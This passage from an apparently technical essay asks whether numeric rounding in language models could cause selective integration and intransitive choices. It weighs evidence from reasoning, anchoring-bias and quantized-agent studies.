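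The two pairs were chosen to make a point, so they don't show which policy does better on average. Even the first result depends on when the agent rounds. If it rounds after each addition, the lossless totals are 9 and 6 in the first pair and 6 and 9 in the second, so it chooses correctly both times. A fair comparison would repeat the simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues with realistic rounding instead of bell-shaped noise, and would also test higher gain as an alternative.

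### Is the rounding too far from the choice?

The worked case differs from a language model, in which rounding affects billions of small products and no single stored number represents "the total for Bali". Even so, errors from deep inside the network did reach the choice in the reward models, which reversed decisions at rates that roughly tracked the gap between the two final scores. But discounting the option that is worse on an attribute requires comparing options one attribute at a time, and we lack evidence that models do this.

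Chips add up products at 32 bits, so the error within a layer is early, arising before the sum. Early error gives no reason to discount losing values. A system does round totals coarsely when it converts a layer's output to a few bits for the next layer, and when it stores a 4-bit cache or recurrent state. Late noise could build up in those places, although engineers often protect them with extra bits.

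A model can also write out its reasoning or use a calculator, which would make the precision of its weights matter much less. Reasoning seems to reduce some human-like biases. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring, the pull of an opening figure, in simulated price negotiations. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that reasoning was the most effective remedy it tested, but none removed the bias.

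There is less evidence on whether reasoning improves transitivity. The portfolio and moral studies turned reasoning off and read a single token, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether deliberation would help. Three of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reasoned before answering, and all three still showed excess violations, so reasoning doesn't guarantee transitivity. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had the largest excess in all four tasks, but it was also the smallest model, so this doesn't show that reasoning made it worse.

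Low precision can also impair tool use. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found some everyday coding and data tasks on which 4-bit agents used a median of 66 per cent more energy per completed task than 8-bit ones. The 4-bit agents wrote malformed tool calls, reran tests that had already passed, and gave more wrong answers. But a working calculator gives an exact total, and an agent with exact totals has no late noise to justify a selective policy.

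The remaining decisions are those a system makes without writing anything first, such as scoring a reply, choosing an expert or picking which part of a long text to consult. A calculator can't help with these. But the parts that make them usually score each option separately and choose the highest. Such parts can't perform selective integration at any precision, because it requires comparing the options on each attribute before adding anything up. The best remaining candidate for selective integration is a judge that reads two options together and answers immediately.
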